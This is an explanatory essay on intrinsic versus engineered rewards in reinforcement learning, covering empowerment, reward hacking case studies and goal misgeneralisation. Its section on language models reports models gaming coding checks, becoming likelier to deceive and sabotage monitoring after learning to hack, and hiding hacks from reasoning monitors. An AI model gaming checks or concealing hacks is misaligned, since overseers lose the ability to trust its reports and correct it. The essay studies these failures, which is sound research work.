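# Intrinsic versus engineered rewards in reinforcement learning: can task-free objectives replace task-specific ones?

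## What engineered and intrinsic rewards are, and what is claimed for each

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually a person writes the rule that produces this number for one task, such as winning a game, reaching a door or keeping a robot on its feet. Such a rule is called an engineered reward, or task reward. Another line of research uses intrinsic rewards, which are computed from the agent's own observations, actions and predictions, without reference to any task. Some intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to encounter things it could not predict (curiosity), and others encourage it to be in a position to affect what happens next (empowerment).

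Some researchers think intrinsic rewards can partly replace engineered ones, and a few think they can replace them entirely.

### The learning loop and an engineered reward

One example is a pendulum, a rod that hangs from a pivot, with a motor too weak to lift it straight up. The agent has to rock the rod back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, then catch it and balance it there.

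At each time step *t* the agent observes a state, here the rod's angle and angular velocity, and picks an action, here a torque. The physics produces the next state, and a reward function returns a reward *r*ₜ. The rule by which the agent picks actions from what it observes is its policy, and the rule may be random. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out the usual objective: find the policy with the largest expected discounted return,

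*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of an immediate one.

Nothing in this mathematics settles where the rewards come from. A designer has to supply them. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a ready-made environment for testing learning algorithms, uses

*r* = −(θ² + 0.1 θ̇² + 0.001 τ²)

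where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ the angular velocity and τ the torque. A rod that stands still at the top with the motor off earns 0, the maximum. One that hangs still at the bottom earns −π², about −9.9, and one that whips through the top at the speed limit of 8 radians per second earns −6.4. The coefficients are the designer's judgement that being upright matters most, being still matters less, and saving effort hardly matters.

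Another designer judged differently. In CSuite, a separate collection of environments, the default pendulum reward is 1 when the rod is near upright and 0 otherwise. The task sounds the same, but the learning problem is not. Under the Farama formula even a small swing changes the score, so the agent has some guidance from the start. Under the CSuite rule the agent earns nothing, whatever it tries, until it happens to bring the rod almost vertical. (Designers also write formulas on which an agent can score highly while failing at the job, the problem known as reward hacking.)

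### A pendulum with no task reward

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, gave their pendulum controller no task reward, not even one for keeping the rod upright. For any state, the controller computes the state's empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent could influence where the rod will be half a second later. It then applies the torque that leads to the most empowered state within reach, and repeats. Starting with the rod at the bottom and a torque limit of 1 newton metre, the controller ran the motor at full strength to build up the swing, brought the rod to the top after about 13 seconds and held it there with very small corrections.

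It went to the top because a weak motor has the most influence over the future where the system is most sensitive. Gravity carries a disturbed rod further away near the top but pulls it back near the bottom. If a simple pendulum one metre long gets a small kick of angular velocity *v*, half a second later its angle has shifted by about 0.73*v* if it was at the top, compared with about 0.32*v* if it was at the bottom.

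This result is striking but narrower than it looks. The controller started with the pendulum's equations of motion, whereas the simple reinforcement learning algorithms that Tiomkin and colleagues contrast it with have to learn from experience what the motor does. The top of the swing also happened to be both the most empowered state and the one a designer would ask for. The same controller would have swung the rod up even if the designer had wanted it to hang at the bottom.

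### Intrinsic does not mean internal

The term "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where an intrinsically motivated person does something for its own sake and an extrinsically motivated person does it for a separate outcome. Writers on machine learning have often confused this distinction with whether the reward signal arises inside or outside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, separate the two distinctions using the example of a child doing homework. If she works to avoid being punished by her parents, her motive is external and extrinsic. If she works because she thinks it will get her the job she dreams of, her motive is internal, since nobody is pressing her, but still extrinsic. Her motive is intrinsic only if she works because she enjoys the problems. Hunger is also an internal but extrinsic motive, because the signal arises in the animal's body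 but the animal acts to get food.

For machines too, the location of the reward signal is a poor guide to whether the reward is intrinsic. The textbook diagram shows reward arriving from the environment, which makes every reward look external. Barto (2012) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the "agent" in that diagram is only the component that learns from reward, and that the component producing the reward signal is also inside the animal or robot. On that reading, all reward signals are internal, whether they come from the taste of food or the pleasure of a puzzle.

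In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek distinguish engineered rewards, which are written for a particular problem, from intrinsic rewards, which are meant to help with a wide class of problems. Oudeyer and Kaplan offer a stricter test, under which an intrinsic measure compares pieces of information with one another regardless of what they mean. The Farama formula fails this test because its writer had to know which number was the angle and that zero meant up. A reward for surprise passes because it works the same way on any stream of numbers.

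Under either criterion, someone still has to design the reward. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* even classes intrinsic motivation as one kind of engineered reward, with some justification. A designer chooses how far ahead to calculate empowerment and which parts of the future state count. In an early experiment by Barto and Şimşek, a simulated agent in a playroom earned intrinsic reward for surprising events, but the experimenters had decided beforehand that only changes in light and sound would count as events. The designer of an intrinsic reward does leave out the task, and "engineered" here always means engineered for a task.

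Barto himself came to doubt that there is a clean line between the two kinds of reward. He sees a continuum between eating, which contributes to an animal's reproductive success quickly and directly, and play, which contributes slowly and through a long chain of causes. For artificial agents, the practical test is whether anyone had to specify the task, which is usually easy to determine.

### Coupling, entropy and mutual information

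Many intrinsic rewards, especially empowerment, depend on agent-environment coupling. The agent's actions change the environment, and the environment determines what the agent senses and what its next action can achieve. In the pendulum, torque moves the rod, and the rod's position determines how much effect the next torque will have.

Measuring such a coupling takes two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random variable *X* is the average amount of information needed to learn its value,

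*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is seldom news. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains in *X* once *Y* is known.

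Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a coin to heads and one that turns it to tails, and presses them equally often. If the buttons always work, the press determines the result, and the mutual information between press and result is 1 bit. If each button works nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. If the buttons are disconnected and the coin lands at random, it is zero, although the result still has 1 bit of entropy. Mutual information therefore distinguishes an agent's influence from noise, which entropy alone cannot do.

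If the buttons work perfectly but the agent only ever presses "heads", the result never varies, so the mutual information is zero even though the agent has full control of the coin. Empowerment avoids this problem by taking the largest mutual information the agent *could* create, over all the ways it might choose its actions.

### The claim

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) experiment with groups of agents that seek empowerment, but their introduction makes a general case for intrinsic rewards. They write that engineered rewards are task-specific, hard to design and prone to produce brittle solutions. Intrinsic rewards are supposed to do better in three respects, each of which can be tested separately.

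The behaviour is generic in that it arises from how the agent and environment are coupled rather than from a task chosen by the designer. The pendulum, for example, rises even though the designer never specified that as a goal.

An agent can also reuse the behaviour by combining and refining it for specific tasks. In Barto and Şimşek's playroom, for example, making a toy monkey cry out takes fourteen steps involving a light switch, a blue block that turns on music, a ball and a bell. An agent that has already learned from intrinsic rewards to work the light, start the music and ring the bell only has to put those three skills in order.

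Finally, Shah and colleagues say the behaviour gives the agent a local incentive that protects it against random or adversarial disturbances that would derail "a naively task-optimized strategy". They cite Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, a study that involved two of the same researchers. The word "naively" matters because outperforming an agent trained without such disturbances is little evidence about task-optimised agents in general.

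### Replacing task rewards, or preparing for them

Advocates also differ in how much they claim for intrinsic rewards. The strong thesis is that intrinsic rewards replace task objectives. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) drop the idea that behaviour maximises reward and propose that agents act to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as they can. On this view, food matters because it lets the agent keep moving. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* presents the proposal as a reversal of the usual view that curiosity evolved to serve reward. The proposal is at least coherent as a theory of why animals behave as they do. As a recipe for machines, it faces the problem of the unwanted swing-up, because people build machines to do particular things, and an objective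 with no task in it produces those things only when they coincide with its own optimum.

The weak thesis is that intrinsic rewards prepare an agent for tasks, or supplement a task reward that somebody still has to write. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, treats the knowledge and skills they produce as useful later, when the agent turns to its user's goals. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) likewise recommends building internal representations that help an agent cope when its objectives are new or underspecified.

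According to Aubret and colleagues, the main way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is a weighted sum. Barto and Şimşek point out that adding an intrinsic reward redefines the problem, and that the agent may pursue the intrinsic reward at the expense of the task. They suggest letting this reward fade, or confining it to an early developmental phase.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani write that empowerment can "replace or enhance" task-driven behaviour. Their cushioning experiments test only whether it can enhance such behaviour, since the agents follow a task policy part of the time and seek empowerment the rest. Shah and colleagues leave combining their method with task rewards to future work.

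### What a fair test needs

All three parts of the claim are comparative, so testing any of them requires a competently built task-optimised agent as a baseline. The baseline should have the same data, knowledge of the dynamics and exposure to disturbance as the intrinsically motivated agent. For each part of the claim, a different one of these conditions is easy to neglect.

A fair test of genericity gives both controllers the same knowledge of the dynamics. An intrinsically rewarded pendulum controller that has the equations of motion should be compared with a task-specific controller that also has them, and such task-specific controllers solve the swing-up. Tiomkin and colleagues report that their empowerment landscape qualitatively resembles the value function that standard optimal control derives from a reward for reaching the top. This is evidence that the intrinsic objective agrees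 with the engineered solution on one task, but not that it is superior. A direct test of genericity would use one intrinsic objective, with its settings unchanged, across many bodies and environments, and would include cases where the useful behaviour is not the one that most obviously increases empowerment.

A test of whether learning can be reused should count the data used to acquire it. Baldassarre describes a two-phase design in which the agent first explores with no task or task reward, then has to solve tasks it has not met. Barto adds that the agent should be scored on a whole set of tasks, because one task cannot show the value of general competence. If the first phase takes two million steps of interaction and saves 100,000 steps on each later task, the savings equal the initial steps only at the twentieth task. A comparison that counts only the second phase leaves out those two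 million steps. A stricter comparison would also give the competing agent two million steps to practise on a range of engineered tasks.

Cushioning concerns how a policy performs under disturbance. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani took policies made for undisturbed conditions and added noise or obstacles without retraining the policies. This tests whether empowerment can rescue an existing policy, but not whether it works better than training the task policy with the disturbances from the start. The size of the drop in score is also not enough to compare agents. An agent that falls from 10 points to 9 loses proportionally less than one that falls from 100 to 80, but it still performs much worse.

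The word "robust" is also often used for three different abilities. Transfer is the ability to use earlier learning when the goal changes, as when an agent that learned to balance the rod must now spin it at a steady rate. Generalisation is the ability to achieve the same goal, without further practice, in an environment absent from training, such as one with a rod twice as long. Robustness in the strict sense is how little performance falls when noise, pushes, altered dynamics or an opponent disturb the agent at a task it already performs. These categories can overlap, since a longer rod also changes the dynamics, and experiments sometimes test more than one at once. In one test by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, an agent must travel down a hallway using a policy that assumes neither obstacles nor noise. The obstacle tests generalisation and the noise tests robustness, so success when both are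 present reflects a mixture of the two.

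## How hand-designed rewards fail: case reports and experiments

The complaint that engineered rewards are hard to write and produce brittle behaviour covers four different failures. Sometimes the reward measures something slightly different from what the designer wanted, and the agent exploits the difference. Sometimes reward arrives too rarely for the agent to learn from it. A reward can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. And sometimes the reward is right, but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Replacing the task reward with an intrinsic one would help with only some of these failures.

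### The boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

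An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a course takes 100 seconds to complete and has 20 targets worth 50 points each. Crossing the finish line earns 1,000 points and ends the game, so a boat that hits every target and finishes collects 2,000 points. Now suppose three targets stand close together and reappear, so a boat can circle them every 10 seconds for 150 points a lap. If the game stops after 300 seconds, the circling boat makes 30 laps and collects 4,500 points.

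A finishing bonus above 3,500 points would make finishing the race worth more than circling. But if someone later doubled the time limit, circling would earn 9,000 points and the bonus would have to exceed 8,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second and no time limit, circling is still worth more, at about 1,420 points against about 980 for finishing, because the bonus comes late and shrinks to 366. Awarding points for each target only once would solve the problem, but this fix is obvious only after watching a lap in the lagoon and hard to think of beforehand.

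In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases of this kind. In one, a designer wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of a bug in the simulator. Replacing the formula with human judgement did not always help. An agent learning to grasp a ball hovered its hand between the ball and the camera, and the person judging it thought it had grasped the ball.

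The list proves that reward hacking happens in many kinds of system and for several different reasons. It cannot show how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which the reward worked, and people send in the cases that are surprising or funny. Without knowing the total number of projects, we can't tell whether sixty cases would make reward hacking common or rare.

### When a more capable agent does worse

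In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately induced reward hacking to study when it appears. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing in a known way from a stated true reward, for four simulated environments (highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents on the proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

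With five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at a particular network size. The goal of one traffic task was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake, so average speed rose while the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

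A designer could easily have missed the problem. In most of the tasks the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for fully trained agents, so the proxy would have looked good in a check of sample behaviour. Testing a small agent first would not have revealed the problem either, because the small agents behaved well.

Pan and colleagues chose proxies with known flaws, so five out of nine is not a failure rate for rewards in general. One of the five is also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and they count as worse only because the stated true reward was the cost of treatment. A flawed proxy can also be good enough, although it is hard to know in advance which ones are. In Riverraid, agents that earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible generally scored more game points as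 their networks grew, because they flew better.

### Too little reward to learn from

Rewarding only the outcome, with 1 for finishing the race and 0 for everything else, is an obvious defence against hacking, but it gives almost all early attempts the same score, as with the pendulum that earned nothing until it was nearly upright. The same problem would arise in a corridor with 20 forks, where any wrong turn sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses left or right at random would get through about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), and every other attempt would earn 0, even one that got 19 forks right.

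Designers therefore add rewards for progress, which is known as reward shaping. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common remedy of replacing a reward for reaching the goal with one based on the distance still to go. This works well in an open field, but in a maze where the way out first leads away from the exit, it penalises the right move and can leave the agent pressed against the wall nearest the exit. Fixing sparse rewards this way can thus create a new opportunity for hacking, as with the boat's targets, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as a shaping reward that went wrong.

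One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but few of the designers whose work Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) seem to have used it. Of 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 clearly used shaping. The designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking, for not changing lanes, or even for steering straight at all times. These are rules of thumb about good driving, and each is wrong in some situations, such as when a pedestrian steps into the lane. Of the 13 papers, none of the eight that the review examined most closely stated which part of the reward was shaping and which was the actual objective.

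Knox and colleagues also compared two scenarios under the published rewards. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They could calculate the total reward for both scenarios in nine papers, and in seven of those the crash earned more reward than staying parked.

Even a fairly careful designer can write such a reward. Suppose a car gets 1 point per metre of progress and loses 100 points for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, and a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 5,000 points puts the parked car ahead on this trip, but the penalty only cancels the points from 5 kilometres of driving, so driving still beats parking for any car that crashes less than once every 5 kilometres. By the same reasoning, Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine rewards required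 a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the strictest one, driving would still beat parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

These findings describe the reward formulas, and the cars trained with them may have driven better than the formulas required. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Lenient penalties also have a practical use, because an agent that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and if it receives the full penalty each time, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it as the agent improves, though the designer then has to get that schedule right too.

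### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Eight driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, watched its behavior and adjusted the formula. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same practice more widely, with 92% of 24 practitioners reporting it for their most recent reward, and tested its effects.

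Booth and colleagues tested reward functions in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, with a simple algorithm called Q-learning.

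One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents accumulated a true score of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 over training. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same function yielded only about 5,000 to 20,000. When Booth and colleagues ranked all 5,196 functions under each setting, the rank correlation between settings (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) never exceeded 0.12. Many of those functions are combinations nobody would seriously propose, but a second test used 107 that practitioners had written, and switching between four algorithms changed their order nearly as much.

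This can bias comparisons between intrinsic and engineered rewards. If experimenters use a task reward tuned for one algorithm with a different algorithm, the task-optimised agent may do worse because of the mismatch, and they would then credit the intrinsic reward with an advantage it does not have.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the grid. The intended behaviour was optimal under 25 of the 30 final rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant assigned 1 to the state they thought best (neither hungry nor thirsty), −1 to the worst (both hungry and thirsty), and 0.3 to one they thought tolerable (hungry but not thirsty). With that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting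 0.3 at every step.

The participant had graded each situation by how good it was, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, which is also why the boat stayed in the lagoon. About 83% of participants made remarks that graded situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

Almost all participants (97%) also shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain true score. Under two of the algorithms, the true score was the best of all 107 rewards. So some of the trouble with engineered rewards comes from designers trying to fix a sparsity problem they do not have. The study also found that 68% of the participants it could assess had overfitted their reward, but this is less convincing. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and dropped beat their final choice by a set margin under at least one of three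 algorithms, so a final choice that held up under the other two still counted as overfitted.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In another video game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns 10 points when it reaches a coin. This reward is correct if the designer wants the agent to get coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the pits, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

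Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new environment the agent remains capable but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. In training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, and it is probably easier to learn. The same thing happened to agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. After training in mazes with few keys, they kept collecting every key in mazes that had far more keys than chests.

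An agent can score respectably despite this failure, because even a policy that ignores coins sometimes runs into one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained this way picked up the coin in 59% of levels, but the baseline agent did so in 55.5%.

More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know what to vary, since these games already generated a new layout for every level and that variety had not helped.

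### Reward hacking in language models

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight situations where they could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the model has to work through a set of tasks stored in files, but one file is empty. The model can tell from its instructions that the program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so a made-up answer would pass. Every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight situations.

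They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair the trained model cheated more, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. Coding made up much of the training, so this suggests that the models learned to cheat on coding problems and that some of this behavior carried over to other tasks. Part of the increase may just reflect greater competence, since the untrained models sometimes made too little progress in the harder situations to be able to cheat.

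Unlike Krakovna's list, these studies measure how often reward hacking occurs, but the rates depend too heavily on the test to be averaged. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, gathers several. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on another were retrieved rather than worked out. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce classed nearly 2% as severe cases of overstating success or evading checks. The evidence is mixed on whether Pan's result holds for language models. More capable models hack more on some of the benchmarks in Rogero's review, but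 less on another, SpecBench.

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the task. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models that learned to hack their training tasks became much more likely to deceive, disrupt the systems that monitored them and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, for reasons that remain unclear.

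Training can also teach a model to hack without mentioning it. Google found this in a small run, not part of any production model, where the training signal acted on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. A developer who relied on reading the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

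### Engineered rewards that work, and rewards that machines write

Engineered rewards can also work well, so these cases don't show that they usually fail. The programs that beat the best human players at Go learned from a reward for winning, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely from checks on its answers. A standard simulated walker learns to walk from a reward that adds points for staying upright and moving forward and subtracts points for effort. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the ingenuity behind the flipped block also produced AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped to win the game. The outcomes differed because winning at Go is easy to specify exactly.

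Writing rewards is also becoming easier to automate. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write several reward functions as code, trains an agent with each, and feeds the results back to the language model to get better versions. On 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) lists several successors, including RF-Agent, which organises the attempts as a tree search, and REvolve, which evolves rewards using human feedback.

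Eureka does much of the tedious work of designing rewards, which weakens the argument that engineered rewards take too much expert time. But someone still has to specify the task. Eureka uses a measure of success to choose among its candidate rewards, and if that measure is a flawed proxy, a more thorough search will find rewards that exploit the flaw more fully. The method is also still trial and error, only faster, so its rewards may suit only the algorithm used in training.

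Other researchers try to catch designers' mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, much as Knox and colleagues compared the crash with the parked car. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends work on such a score from tuning rewards to learning them. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. An agent whose reward was written for grass and gravel would then be cautious about a new kind of terrain, instead of assuming it was harmless because the reward did not mention it. Booth and colleagues' opposite-corners result supports this approach, since many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layout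 but wrong for the hard one.

### Which failures intrinsic rewards share

Reward hacking can happen without a task-specific reward, and even without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two rewards as a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that when the agent can choose any stochastic policy, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. It also applies when the first reward is empowerment or curiosity and the second is whatever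 the designer hoped to achieve. If a designer adopts an intrinsic reward because it tends to produce useful behaviour, that reward is a loose proxy for usefulness, since it contains no information about the intended use. Intrinsic rewards can also fail in their own ways. For example, a source of endless noise can hold a curious agent's attention.

An intrinsic reward cannot be hacked if the researcher's only purpose is to see what a curious agent does, because then no behaviour counts as a mistake. This defence could apply to research on why animals play, but not to building a useful robot.

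Intrinsic rewards have an advantage when task rewards are sparse. Surprise or influence can be calculated at almost every step, so the agent in the corridor would have something to learn from long before it reached the end, and nobody would have to decide which intermediate steps to reward. But an agent that moves through the corridor out of curiosity may also spend its time on something more surprising than the exit.

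Overfitting to an algorithm is probably a problem for both task rewards and intrinsic rewards. Booth and colleagues tested only task rewards, but an intrinsic reward also has settings, such as how far ahead to calculate empowerment, and researchers choose these by looking at what the agent does. The designer of a task reward can check the settings against the true score, but without a task there is no true score.

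Goal misgeneralisation comes from learning, whether the reward is intrinsic or engineered. If an agent trains on curiosity in buildings where new things are always behind doors, it may learn to go through doors, and keep doing so in a building where every room is empty. An agent that still receives its intrinsic reward in the new building can correct itself. This is a benefit of a reward that needs no human to supply it, though the CoinRun agent could also have corrected itself if it had kept receiving reward for coins. The pendulum controller recalculated its empowerment at every step, so it had no learned goal to misgeneralise. The same would be true of a planner that knew the rules of CoinRun and calculated the way to the coin.

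## What the main intrinsic objectives compute

Intrinsic rewards differ from one another as much as they differ from task rewards. An agent rewarded for surprise may stay forever in front of a television that shows only static, while one rewarded for empowerment has no reason to stay there. This difference follows from the reward formulas, which also determine what each agent must know to compute its reward.

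### Empowerment

An agent can send messages to itself through the world. It acts, the environment carries the effects, and its own sensors pick them up some steps later. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that any way of choosing actions could get through it:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), with the maximum over all distributions *p*(*a*)

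Here *s* is the current state, *A* is an action or a sequence of actions, and *S*′ is what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information equals *H*(*S*′|*s*) − *H*(*S*′|*A*,*s*), so a state scores highly if the agent's actions can lead to many different outcomes and the outcome of each action is predictable. In a world without randomness, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach.

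Suppose an agent on a large square grid senses its position and can move north, south, east or west. In the open, its four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the agent looks two moves ahead in the open, its sixteen possible sequences end in only nine cells, because north-then-east and east-then-north arrive at the same place, and its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If the agent instead moves in a random direction whatever it chooses, four outcomes are still possible, but its choice doesn't affect which one occurs, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If a random half of its moves are replaced by random ones, its one-move empowerment in the open is 0.45 bits.

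Small details of the setup can change these numbers. For the four-move agent, a cell beside one straight wall scores 2 bits, the same as an open cell, because bumping into the wall lets the agent stand still, which it cannot do in the open. The agents in Klyubin and colleagues' grids can also stand still as a fifth action. For them, an open cell scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits and the cell by the wall scores 2, so they have a reason to leave the wall, unlike the four-move agent.

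In a maze, empowerment tends to be highest in cells from which the average walk to the other cells is short. If a predator eats the agent, every action then has the same effect, so empowerment is zero. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to stay away from the predator.

The choice of sensor matters too, because only influence that the agent can perceive counts. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in the companion paper *Empowerment*, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but you will never know that you have this control if you never perceive the result.

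### Imagined actions and real ones

The maximum in the formula ranges over hypothetical behaviour. The agent in the corner would reach it by making each of the two free moves a third of the time and splitting the remaining third between the blocked moves. Choosing all four equally often would yield only 1.5 bits, because half of the attempts would leave the agent in the corner. The agent does not use these probabilities to choose its moves. Like the pendulum controller, it takes the action that leads to the most empowered state within reach, which here means stepping out along one of the walls.

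In *Empowerment*, a review of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the agent calculates only how it *could* affect the world. The pendulum controller could therefore evaluate a range of random torques while applying one definite torque. An agent that maximises empowerment increases the options available to it but need not use any of them.

Empowerment is normally computed over open-loop sequences of imagined actions, which the agent fixes in advance. In closed-loop, or process, empowerment, each imagined action can depend on what the agent has just observed. This version can be higher but is harder to compute.

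### How to compute it

In a small world with some randomness, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probing distribution. It starts with all actions equally likely. For each action, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that action's outcome distribution from the outcome distribution of the current mixture of actions. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its divergence, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats.

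In the corner, half of the initial mixture stays put, so each blocked move gets a factor of 2. Each free move leads to a place that only a quarter of the mixture reaches, so it gets a factor of 4. After rescaling, each free move has a probability of 1/3 and each blocked move 1/6, which is already the best distribution. Noisier problems take more rounds, but the main obstacle is the number of sequences, which exceeds a million with four moves over ten steps.

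Dividing a continuous space into cells can also create false differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can end up at "1" or "2", but from 1.0 it always ends up at "1". The agent therefore looks more empowered at 1.5, although every point on the line is alike.

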